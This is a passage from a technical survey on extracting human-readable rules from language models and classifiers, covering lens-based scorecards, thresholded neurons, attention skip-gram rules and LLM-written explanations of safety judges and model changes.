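For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the lens finds "bad", "worse" and, at the token "soooo", "amazing". Only "bad" is in the text. On the scorecard, "amazing" counts towards a positive verdict, but "bad" and "worse" outweigh it, so the total is −2.255 and the predicted verdict is negative. The Boolean formula can predict a positive verdict only if "bad" and "worse" are both absent, so it also predicts a negative one. Both predictions match the classifier's verdict. In such a formula, "NOT bad" means only that the lens did not find "bad", and does not refer to the phrase "not bad".

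### How few words are enough

Gao and colleagues define a rule's distortion as the probability that it disagrees with the classifier on a new input, so fidelity is 1 minus distortion. The minimum state budget is the smallest number of variables that keeps distortion within a chosen tolerance δ:

K*(δ) = min { K : some rule with K variables has distortion ≤ δ }

No fast general method for finding this number is known, but Gao and colleagues could try every combination of one or two variables. On the messages used to build the rules, with a tolerance of 10%, scorecards need one word for spam, two for toxicity, three for formality and at least three for each of the other tasks. On held-out comments, the best two-word toxicity scorecard had a fidelity of 86.3%, below the 90% target.

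The table shows percentage fidelity on held-out messages. The "majority" rule always predicts the more common verdict, and the "literal words" scorecard uses 16 words that occur in the text itself.

| Task | Majority | 16 literal words | 1 lens word | Boolean formula | 16 lens words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0 | 92.3 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| Tweet sentiment | 56.2 | 62.3 | 69.8 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
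| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| Film reviews | 52.2 | 69.8 | 76.0 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 58.3 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 53.7 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 86.0 | 88.8 |

On average, one lens word does better than 16 literal words. The exception is sarcasm, where one lens word barely beats the majority rule, 16 still miss a quarter of the verdicts, and even 64 reach only 82.8% fidelity. Results were similar across other models. In 24 combinations of four tasks and six classifiers, fidelity with 16 lens words ranged from 77.3% to 95.3%.

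Some of this fidelity comes from the rule and the classifier both being right. The classifier misjudged 281 of the 3,300 held-out messages, and the 16-word scorecards reproduced 66.2% of those errors, against 50.9% for literal words. On the messages the classifier got right, the scorecards' fidelity works out at about 90%. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's verdicts, average fidelity fell only from 88.8% to 88.7%. The scorecards therefore predict the classifier's correct verdicts much better than its mistakes, which are often what an auditor wants to predict.

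### What the words stand for

On average across the tasks, only 9.8% of the lens words that J-Miner found were literal matches, meaning they appeared in the message. This share ranged from 1.5% for toxicity to 27.0% for formality. Scorecards reached 88.6% without the literal matches and 63.3% with only those matches. The predictive information is therefore mostly in the model's internal states rather than in the presence of particular words.

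The rules are also less readable than they look. A person can see whether a tweet contains "amazing", but has to run the lens to find out that "soooo" produces the reading "amazing". That word may be a poor name for what the activation represents, which is perhaps just strong feeling.

Some lens words might also represent the verdict itself, since "bad" nearly means "negative". Gao and colleagues have some evidence against this. At layer 14, the label read directly from the end of the prompt matches the final verdict only 55% to 60% of the time on sentiment, film reviews and toxicity, but rules built from layer 14 alone match it 83% to 89% of the time. However, the classifier could already have formed a provisional verdict at the message's tokens. When they ignored readings from the last token of each comment, the toxicity scorecard's fidelity fell from 90.5% to 85.5%, so some of the useful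 information is at that token, where the model has read the whole comment.

The choice of variables makes little difference to the fit. On four tasks, 16-variable scorecards averaged 89.9% fidelity with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% with the logit lens and 91.7% with features from sparse autoencoders. The Jacobian lens does give the variables more readable names. Of its 64 selected variables, 63 were complete English words, compared with 24 of 64 for the logit lens. As the Rashomon effect would suggest, fidelity can't show which of these three sets of variables, if any, the classifier uses.

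### Better predictions from worse evidence

J-Miner needs the classifier's activations to evaluate its rules. To test whether the rules could work without them, Gao and colleagues trained a text reader, a separate network with 33 million weights, to predict from the message alone which of the 16 words the lens would detect. The existing scorecard then turned these predictions into a verdict.

One reader was trained only on the lens readings, and a second was trained jointly on the readings and the classifier's verdict probabilities. The table compares both with the actual readings, and its last column gives the F1 score for recovering the readings.

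| Input to the scorecard | Fidelity | Match to the actual readings |
|---|---|---|
| Actual readings | 88.8% | 1 |
| Reader trained on readings | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Reader trained on readings and verdicts | 93.3% | 0.655 |

The scorecard predicts the classifier's verdict better when some of its inputs are wrong. The jointly trained reader got all 16 words right for only 17.1% of messages and got an average of 4.2 wrong per message. But when its errors changed the score, they moved it towards the classifier's verdict 91.0% of the time. They corrected the scorecard's prediction on 8.3% of messages and made it wrong on 3.9%, a net gain of 4.4 points. Even the first reader benefited somewhat in this way, because Gao and colleagues chose which saved version to use by its agreement with the classifier.

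For the *Twilight* tweet, the first reader missed "amazing" and added seven negative words that the lens had not found. The score fell from −2.255 to −8.782, but the verdict stayed the same. A user would see a correct prediction and a confidently stated list of reasons, most of them invented.

The drop in F1 between the two readers is small and would be weak evidence on its own. The pattern is clearer for sarcasm, where joint training raised fidelity from 84.8% to 89.3% while the match fell from 0.466 to 0.363. The actual readings gave a fidelity of only 75.0%. A surrogate can therefore predict a model's verdicts better while reproducing the evidence inside the model less well.

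### Deleting the words behind a reading

In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the input. For each message, they took the lens word that contributed most to the scorecard's total, found the tokens where it appeared in the lens's output, and deleted the words containing those tokens. The scorecard predicts which way the classifier's margin (its score for verdict 1 minus its score for verdict 0) should then move. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of words at random.

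In one toxic comment, the lens output "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting both words moved the margin from +7.00 to −6.13, which changed the classification to non-toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" instead did not change the classification.

Across the six tasks, the targeted deletions moved the margin in the predicted direction only about 61% of the time, compared with about 48% for the random ones. The difference was 12.45 percentage points overall, and ranged from 6.73 points for sarcasm to 21.46 for toxicity. The test covered only the 2,074 of 3,300 messages that met its conditions, such as losing less than half their words.

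The result supports the view that the lens locates words that matter to the classifier, but it doesn't show that the named variable matters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a deletion can change several variables at once, so the test doesn't isolate the causal effect of any one. For example, deleting "dark" and "shameless" switched off "hate" and three other variables. Random deletion is also a weak baseline, because it will often remove words like "the". Deleting the words that a literal-word rule ranks highest would have been a harder comparison.

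A more direct test would change the activation without changing the text. The lens makes this possible because each vocabulary word corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues use these directions to swap one concept for another inside a model. Gao and colleagues did not test their rules this way, but Sovrano and colleagues ablated the neurons behind theirs.

### Rules over thresholded neurons

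NEUROLOGIC, the method of Geng and colleagues, makes predicates from neurons first and looks for readable meanings afterwards. A neuron becomes a predicate through a threshold t: the predicate holds if the activation is at least t. For each class, the method picks the threshold that maximises purity:

purity(t) = share of the class with activation ≥ t + share of all other inputs with activation < t

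Purity equals 1 plus the difference between the two groups' rates of crossing the threshold, so it ranges from 1 for a neuron that doesn't distinguish the groups to 2 for one that separates them perfectly. NEUROLOGIC and J-Miner therefore select their variables by essentially the same statistic.

NEUROLOGIC keeps the 15 purest neurons for each class and records which of them are on for each example. Each distinct pattern becomes a clause, and a decision tree then prunes the result. Geng and colleagues tested this on DistilBERT, a six-layer transformer with 66 million weights, fine-tuned to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Rules from the first layer labelled 38.92% of tweets correctly, and rules from the last layer 80.58%, nearly the same as the model's 80.59%.

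That near-tie in accuracy doesn't establish fidelity, which is how often the rules and the model make the same prediction. Two classifiers that are each wrong on about 19.4% of tweets could disagree on up to 38.8% if their mistakes fell on different tweets. The last-layer rules are also long, with 114 clauses across the four emotions and four to six predicates in each clause.

Geng and colleagues interpret the neurons by masking one word at a time and checking whether a predicate changes. If masking "sad" switches a neuron's predicate off, they link the predicate to that word and its place in the sentence. In the first two layers, the leading sadness rule depends mostly on function words such as "the" and "of". By the last layer, it depends on "sad", "lost" and "depression". A classifier built from these patterns had an F1 of 0.499 for sadness, which is better than the 0.297 of a standard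 emotion word list but still weak.

The masking shows that a word has a causal effect on a neuron, but Geng and colleagues did not change the neurons to see whether the model's label would change. The evidence for the rules themselves is therefore only predictive.

### Rules between features

In *Soundness-Aware Level*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) look for rules that link internal features to each other instead of to the model's answer. A typical rule would be "if the features for the square-root sign and for 4 are active, the feature for 2 becomes active". They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features across eight layers of each model, and used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to name the features.

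They estimate the strength of a rule from P to Q by counting:

p(Q | P) = [count(P, Q) + β] / [count(P) + 2β]

Here count(P) is the number of texts in which the premise is active, and count(P, Q) is the number of those in which the conclusion is also active, but in fewer layers than the premise. The layer condition roughly approximates the premise coming first. The constant β, for example 1, keeps rare premises from getting extreme values. The counts come from 3,267 maths problems together with each model's own answers.

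In Qwen-2.5-7B, an equivalence sign together with a variable "a" leads to an algebraic equation with an estimated probability of 0.98. The phrase "solve for x" together with "which" leads to "divide both sides" with probability 0.90. Two features for mathematical typesetting lead to "According to the problem" with probability 0.29. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the first rule strict, the second plausible and the third noise.

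The Soundness-Aware Level, or SAL, measures how well a model separates these three kinds of rule. Wu and colleagues make a histogram of rule probabilities for each kind and calculate how far the histograms differ:

SAL = ⅓ × Σ KL(ρ_y ‖ m)

The sum runs over the three kinds, ρ_y is the histogram for kind y, and m is the average of the three histograms. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If a model gives strict and noisy rules the same range of probabilities, its SAL is zero.

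SAL predicted how well models did maths after reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards correct answers. Across seven models, the error rate followed exp(−4.25 × SAL^1.09). Qwen-2.5-7B had a SAL of 0.201 and Llama-3.1-8B had a SAL of 0.058, so the formula gives them error rates of about 48% and 83%. When Wu and colleagues left out each model in turn and predicted its error rate from the others, the formula explained 87% of the variation.

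The fit is strong, but it covers only seven models, and a simpler measure did at least as well. The models' scores on a standard maths test before reinforcement learning ranked them perfectly, while SAL's rank correlation was 0.96. The labels are also questionable, since DeepSeek-R1 agreed with one of the researchers on only 57% of 60 sampled rules.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they made no causal test. They argue that interventions are poorly suited to this kind of rule because "1 + 1" can also activate the feature for 2, so that feature may stay on when the square-root feature is switched off. This is a real complication, but a researcher could avoid it by choosing texts in which only the square root would activate the feature for 2. Their other objection, that interventions would take too much computation, is stronger because there are about 5.8 trillion possible combinations of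 three features, though they could have tested a small sample.

Counting can mislead, since two features can occur together just because both suit the same kind of problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares how strongly features are associated with a behaviour to the effect of setting each one to zero individually, and finds that a stronger association need not mean a larger effect. The same caution applies to the rankings in J-Miner and NEUROLOGIC. Friedman and colleagues instead derive their rules from the attention weights that compute a feature.

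## Reading rules off attention weights

J-Miner and NEUROLOGIC record a model's activations on many inputs and then search for a rule that fits the records. Friedman and colleagues instead start from the trained weights and rearrange the formula for an attention head so that a person can read parts of it as rules. Each rule predicts when one feature of one head is active, which is much narrower than predicting the model's final answer.

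### Splitting attention into pairs of features

The method needs two sets of sparse autoencoder features. Input features describe the residual stream before an attention layer, and output features describe what a single head in that layer produces. An output feature has a direction u, and its activation at position t is

activation = max(0, Σᵢ a(t, i) × [u · Vx(i)])

Here a(t, i) is the attention weight, as before, and the bracketed term is what position i contributes per unit of attention. A negative total becomes zero, which means the feature is off.

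Friedman and colleagues then write each x(i) as a sum of input features, leaving out the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. An input feature k with direction dₖ adds to the bracket in proportion to its value score:

value score(k) = u · Vdₖ

A feature with a positive value score promotes the output feature, and one with a negative value score suppresses it. The same substitution splits up Qx(t) · Kx(i), the quantity that determines how much attention position i gets. It becomes a sum over pairs, each made up of a feature q at the current position (the query) and a feature k at position i (the key). Each pair contributes in proportion to its attention score:

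attention score(q, k) = Qd_q · Kdₖ

Both scores depend only on the trained matrices and the feature directions, so a researcher can calculate them without running the model on any text.

The value score is needed because attention alone does not reliably show what affects an output. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace, which found that attention weights correlate only weakly with how much each input matters. In the formula above, a position can get nearly all the attention and still contribute nothing if its features have value scores of zero.

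The attention score is used to explain why a head gives an earlier word so much attention. Most earlier work on how features combine took the attention pattern on a given prompt as fixed, so it could explain only what the head copied from that word.

### Skip-grams, distractors and counts

A skip-gram rule has the form "k … q". The output feature becomes active when k occurred earlier in the text and q is the current token. The rule applies when k has a positive value score and the pair has a high attention score. For the "If … then" feature in GPT-2 small, the key "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its attention score is 0.132 with "then", 0.089 with "Then" and 0.088 with "you". The pair "If … then" explains most of this feature's behaviour. Other features need more pairs, such as one that responds to writing about cars and combines keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" with queries such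 as "sober", "cruise" and "seat". These examples are easy to read because they come from the first layer, where each input vector corresponds to one token.

An absence rule involves a distractor, an input feature that attracts more attention than the key but has a negative value score. Suppose a key has an attention score of 2 and a value score of +1, and every feature that occurs has an activation of 1. If there is nothing else to attend to, the key gets all the attention and the sum is 1. Now add a distractor with an attention score of 3 and a value score of −0.5. The attention weights become e²/(e² + e³) ≈ 0.27 for the key and e³/(e² + e³) ≈ 0.73 for the distractor, so the sum is

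0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.10

The output feature switches off, although the key and the query are both still in the text.

The distractor takes attention away from the key and also adds a negative amount to the sum. If its value score were 0, the sum would fall only to 0.27 and the feature would stay on. In real cases, the loss of attention may matter more. Friedman and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of web addresses unless the text contains "twitter". The key is "://" and the query is "com". The attention scores for "://" and "twitter" are 0.079 and 0.097, and their value scores are 0.119 and −0.007, respectively. With equal activations, "twitter" would need 17 times as much attention as "://" to make the sum negative, so it must work mainly by drawing attention away.

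Counting rules arise when features that promote and suppress the output occur in varying numbers. In the worked example, a second copy of the key switches the feature back on:

| Earlier text | Attention to keys | Attention to distractor | Sum | Output feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 key | 1.00 | none | 1.00 | on |
| 1 key, 1 distractor | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.10 | off |
| 2 keys, 1 distractor | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.14 | on |

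With these scores, the feature is active only if the key occurs more than 1.36 times as often as the distractor.

A head can also count without a distractor, by always giving some attention to the token that marks the start of the text. If that token and each copy of a word have equal scores, one copy of the word gets half the attention, two copies together get two-thirds and three get three-quarters, so the activation rises with the count. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times. They give only a few such examples and do not estimate how common counting is.

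### How well skip-grams fit

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features for every attention head in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They took their input features from an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible query-key pairs. To shorten the list, they kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores.

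They ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs in two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies each pair's attention score by its value score. The gradient-based ranking uses data as well as weights. It multiplies each pair's attention score by a dummy factor of 1 and measures, on a small set of texts, how fast the output activation changes as that factor changes.

The final rule joins the top pairs with OR. It predicts that the output feature is active if, for at least one pair, the query feature is active at the current position, the key feature is active at that position or an earlier one, and both scores are positive. The rule is again in disjunctive normal form, with two predicates in each clause.

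For each head, they tested the rules on 100 randomly chosen output features. Adding pairs to an OR never lowers recall, and it also improved the overall fit. The gradient-based ranking reached a given recall with fewer pairs but had lower precision. About 100 skip-grams were enough to describe a majority of the features well, although the paper gives no numerical threshold for "well". The fit was worse in later layers, where features also needed more pairs.

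The weight-based ranking probably needs more pairs because weights contain no information about which pairs occur in text. For the "If … then" feature, the second-best key is "Both", and two of its three best queries appear to be features for the 69th and 81st positions in a text. The test passages were 64 tokens long, so pairs with those two queries could not occur.

The scores also come from an easy test. The positive examples are the passages on which a feature is most active, and the negative examples are random passages on which its activation is zero. The test therefore omits weak activations, which are harder to predict, and most near misses, such as passages that contain both "If" and "then" but do not activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that using random negative examples favours recall over precision, because they rarely resemble the positive ones.

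Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples also inflates precision, as in the "asap" example, especially for features that are rarely active. The paper assigns a precision of 1 to rules that never fire, which further inflates precision for short lists of pairs.

### How common distractors are

The paper gives three different figures for absence rules. The abstract reports them in over a fourth of first-layer features, the introduction reports a distractor for over a third of skip-gram features, and the results section reports one for the majority. An appendix chart shows that distractors become more common in higher layers, which could explain why the share is low in the first layer but a majority overall. It doesn't explain the difference between a fourth and a third, though the larger figure may leave out features that no skip-gram describes.

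The paper also gives two slightly different definitions. The one in the results section selects the key with the highest value score and then the best query for that key, while the one in the appendix selects the query-key pair with the highest product of the two scores.

All three figures count potential distractors, and the criterion is easy to meet. Only one of the 24,576 input features has to attract more attention than the key and have a value score even slightly below zero. However, the search considers only the top pair for each output feature, so it misses any distractor that affects other pairs. In real text, 5% to 25% of the passages that match a skip-gram also contain its distractor. Output features are less active on those passages on average, but the passages may differ in other ways too.

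For first-layer features, Friedman and colleagues therefore found the token that most strongly activates each distractor and added one to four copies of it to the start of passages that match the skip-gram. The average activation of the output feature fell further with each added copy. This is good evidence that distractors suppress the features studied, since the rest of the passage stayed the same. A comparison with neutral words would make the evidence stronger, because any added word takes some attention from the key and shifts the rest of the text to later positions.

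The experiment shows an effect on a feature inside the model, not on the model's answer. The autoencoder that defines the feature isn't part of GPT-2, and the experiment doesn't test whether later layers use what the feature detects. A rule can correctly predict when a feature is active even if that feature doesn't affect the next word.

### Why activating examples cannot reveal an absence rule

Researchers name a feature by reading a list of passages that activate it, and a distractor keeps a passage off that list. Someone who studies the "://" feature this way sees many web addresses and concludes that it detects the ends of web addresses. They have no reason to notice that Twitter links are missing, because the list also lacks almost every other word in the language.

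If 5% of matching passages contain the distractor, a random sample of 20 would leave it out 36% of the time even if it had no effect, so its absence from a list of 20 is weak evidence that it affects the feature. Random passages that don't activate the feature are no more helpful, because they rarely contain the rest of the pattern. A reader would need passages that match the skip-gram but don't activate the feature, and would have to suspect the skip-gram already to look for them. A reader can use value and attention scores to find candidate distractors, since a distractor has a negative value score whether or not it appears in the sample.

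For the same reason, a skip-gram rule can score well on the test set even if it omits an important distractor. Most positive examples lack the distractor and most negative examples lack the skip-gram, so the omission hardly affects the score.

### From one head to a whole model

Friedman and colleagues present their rules as a step towards describing a full transformer. In a model made only of attention layers, one could describe a second-layer feature by replacing each input feature with its first-layer rule. The rules then become patterns such as "a … b … c", and their number grows very fast with each layer. If every feature needs 100 skip-grams, a second-layer feature expands into 100 × 100 × 100 = 1 million word patterns, and a third-layer feature into 100 trillion.

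Keeping a name for each intermediate feature avoids this explosion, but the total is still large. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with 2,048 output features each, so 100 skip-grams per feature would come to about 29 million rules, compared with about 28 million weights in its attention layers. Some features need far fewer than 100 rules, but the estimate leaves out absence and counting rules.

Reading rules off attention weights also leaves out the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in GPT-2 small's layers. Friedman and colleagues suggest that one could ignore the MLPs and accept an approximate, incomplete description. That seems a serious limitation, since every layer after the first receives input that an MLP has already altered.

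Even within one head, the rules leave out interactions between features. A skip-gram has one feature at each position, but the attention between two words depends on the sum over all pairs of their features. The features for "if" and "then" might increase attention between the two words while their position features reduce it when the words are far apart, so the rule would hold only at short range. The feature that attracts attention can also differ from the one that promotes the output. For example, a head could compute a feature that is active after an adjective by using position to find the previous word and then using that word's meaning to check that it is an adjective. The search would probably miss this, because it chooses keys by value score alone before it considers attention.

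An attention score means little in isolation, because a position's share of attention also depends on the scores of all the other positions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore uses the weights to compute the fraction of attention each query feature would give to each key feature in the dictionary. The calculation assumes that all the key features are present at once, but a real prompt contains only a few of them.

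The autoencoder's features may also be the wrong units for describing attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds the features that match between query and key without using an autoencoder. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse. In the retrained model, a small set of heads carried information from one position to another on a task about opposites, and features for "large" and "opposite" helped explain why. Sparser attention should leave fewer interactions for rules to describe, but those rules apply to the retrained model rather than the original.

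Two leading research groups have moved away from the goal of describing neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of these networks. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe as a pivot away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Both decisions suggest that a complete set of rules is a long way off, though neither shows that it is impossible.

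Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, is more hopeful in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. If it holds up, researchers could build rules from the model's own neurons and avoid the autoencoder's errors. They would still have to work out when each neuron activates and how neurons combine.

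Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind warns in the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that neurons that look harmless individually could be dangerous in combination. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could form part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. Checking neurons one at a time would miss this, and a thousand neurons make about half a million pairs to check.

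## Rules that language models write in words

Most of the rules described so far use predicates from a fixed list, such as RuleSHAP's 11 topic scores or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A language model can instead read examples of another model's behaviour and write a rule about it in ordinary English. Such a rule can include things that nobody would have thought to list, but someone then has to decide whether its description fits each new text.

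### From single verdicts to a policy

Companies increasingly use language models to judge text written by people or other models. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) try to describe the policy behind such verdicts. They study Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, which label messages harmful or harmless. One method, CLoVE, explains single verdicts, and another, GloVE, merges those explanations into a set of rules.

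For each message, CLoVE collects reasons for both possible verdicts. For each one, a separate language model writes an argument and condenses it into short concepts. CLoVE then finds the words that pushed the judge most towards that verdict, using LIME, an older method that removes words at random and fits a linear model to the results. A language model checks whether those words support each concept, and CLoVE drops the concepts they don't support.

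For example, the judge wrongly labelled "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" harmful. LIME identified "cut off" as evidence of harm and "fish" and "cooking" as evidence against it. The final explanation was that the message is harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry. A developer could learn from this that the judge gives too little weight to context.

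CLoVE does not test whether its concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", although Gajcin and colleagues write that it does. LIME changes the message, which gives some evidence that the words "cut off" affect the judge's decision, but no step adds or removes distressing imagery to see whether the decision changes. The concepts are also hypotheses about the judge that a different model generated.

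GloVE puts all the concepts into a graph, with an arrow from each concept that supports the judge's verdict to each concept in the same explanation that opposes it. It then shrinks the graph over several rounds. In each round, a language model proposes labels for a cluster of similar concepts that support the same verdict, and a program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept entails each label. GloVE chooses the label for which the most concepts have a probability above a threshold t, replaces those concepts with the label and reattaches their arrows to it.

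Errors can build up over the rounds. The paper's guarantee is multiplied by t each round, so with t = 0.9 it falls to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, after five rounds. The selection step also seems to favour vague labels. "Weapon request" and "death threat" both entail "violent content", but they also entail "concerning content", as does almost any other reason for calling a message harmful.

Each remaining concept u gives a rule of the form "IF u DESPITE v₁, …, v_L", where the v's are the opposing concepts that u points to. The rule fires when a text contains u and at least one of the v's, so its logical form is u AND (v₁ OR … OR v_L). This is a strange reading of "despite", because the rule "harmful IF weapon request DESPITE video game context", taken literally, does not cover a weapon request that has nothing to do with games.

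Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to important words. The table gives percentage fidelity on seven sets of test messages.

| Data set | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
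| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |
| Mean | 85 | 52 | 78 | 80 |

GloVE is far better for Granite Guardian, but has no advantage in fidelity for Llama Guard. The highest scores, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative, because these datasets consist of harmful requests and a rule that always answers "harmful" would do nearly as well. GELPE has the opposite problem for Llama Guard, which its fidelity doesn't reveal. Its F1 is only 0.16 on BeaverTails, 0.28 on OpenAIMod and 0.08 on XSTest, against 0.66 to 0.70 for GloVE, presumably because its tree labels almost everything harmless. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) would have revealed both problems.

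The FactReasoner step helps in some cases. Removing it lowered fidelity for Granite Guardian on six of the seven sets, including a drop from 99% to zero on SimpleSafetyTests. Removing it had mixed results for Llama Guard, with fidelity rising on two sets. The full method's fidelity for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 83% in the main comparison but 74% in this experiment, so differences of a few points mean little.

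To test robustness, Gajcin and colleagues took 100 messages from each of five data sets and had a language model surround them with unrelated text, expand them or replace words with synonyms. They also removed spaces, added punctuation, changed capitals and swapped words. The rules' accuracy never fell by more than 10 points, while Granite Guardian's fell by 29 points on OpenAIMod when unrelated text surrounded the message.

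On those OpenAIMod messages, the rules' accuracy rose by 4 points while the judge's fell by 29. This counts against the rules as an explanation of the judge, because they missed a serious weakness that an auditor would want to know about. The paper presents the result as a strength of the rules.

People had trouble using the rules. Eighteen IBM employees saw rules from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted the judge's verdict on ten XSTest prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE. The difference was not significant, and neither score was much better than guessing. However, the GloVE group rated its rules as more useful.

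### Testing hypotheses about a changed model

A rule in words can also describe how two models differ. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a model with a modified version of itself. The behaviour label identifies which model wrote a response, and each rule, or hypothesis, describes a difference between the two models' responses.

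They group a bank of prompts by topic and collect responses from both models. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 responses from each model and describes the difference in at most about 100 words. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next, then reads this description and one response to a held-out prompt. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original model, without any information about which model wrote it.

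The scores give an AUC, which is the probability that a random response from the original model scores higher than a random response from the modified one, with ties counting as half. The measured AUC of a useless hypothesis averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3N) for N scored responses. With 120 responses the standard deviation is 0.053, so one useless hypothesis in 20 would reach about 0.59 by chance.

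If Pope and colleagues tested 135 useless hypotheses at that standard, about seven would pass. They therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For each hypothesis, they calculate a p-value, the probability that a useless hypothesis would do at least as well. They sort the M p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest i for which

p(i) ≤ 0.05 × i / M

and accept the first i hypotheses. On average, this keeps the share of useless hypotheses among the accepted ones to at most 5%. With 135 hypotheses, the first needs a p-value of 0.00037 or less to pass on its own, but if 100 pass together, the weakest can have a p-value of up to 0.037.

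Pope and colleagues first tried this on planted differences. They instructed one copy of a Gemini model to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Taoism. For each persona, they used prompts about the other 35. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, but only about 65% of the prompt groups gave a hypothesis that named the planted persona. The other hypotheses mostly described related but less specific traits. As with RuleSHAP, these rules still fit very well, with a mean AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named the persona.

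They then studied three real changes. Distillation trained a Llama model on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, knowledge editing changed ten facts in another Llama model's weights, and unlearning trained a third to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs. Persona contains statements about personality and values, BOLD contains unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

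| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The knowledge-editing results show the benefit of writing rules in free text. One of the ten edits made the model answer that a man called Abel Seyler lived in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. Afterwards, the model often drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics, and it described entertainers as political figures. No list of general properties would have included these changes. The score on a standard test based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" changed by only about 0.015 on average.

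For unlearning, no hypothesis passed on Persona in any run. On BOLD, the changed model left more answers blank or vague and made more factual errors, but the best AUC was only 0.644. The Persona result suggests that the method doesn't invent differences, but the model's personality may still have changed. Even with 400 scored responses, a hypothesis needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass on its own, and the test can't detect a change that no hypothesis mentions.

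Pope and colleagues warn that a hypothesis can pass even if some of its clauses are not causally accurate. Most hypotheses combine several differences in tone, style and content but get a single score, so one can pass because of one accurate clause while the others add nothing. In a final step, GPT-5 sorts the hypotheses into simpler themes, but the themes don't go through the statistical test.

### Plausible rules and vague rules

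Language models are good at producing reasons that sound sensible, even when they aren't the real ones. CLoVE depends on this ability, since it asks for arguments for both verdicts on every message, including the one the judge rejected. But a model's real rule may not sound sensible. For example, a language model would be unlikely to propose Sovrano's planted rule about interdisciplinarity scores of 1, 3 and 5. Held-out tests wouldn't find such a rule, because they can only reject bad rules that have already been proposed.

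Vague wording causes a different problem, because two readers may disagree about whether a message fits the rule. "Contains distressing imagery" defines a function from messages to yes or no only once a reader has been chosen, whereas "contains 'asap'" gives the same answer whoever checks it. Pope and colleagues found that the choice of reader matters a lot when differences are subtle. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt bank passed when Qwen3-Next scored them, 17 when GPT-5 nano did and 14 when a small Gemini model did. Some hypotheses on TruthfulQA were so unclear about which model did what that the scorer got the two models the wrong way round.

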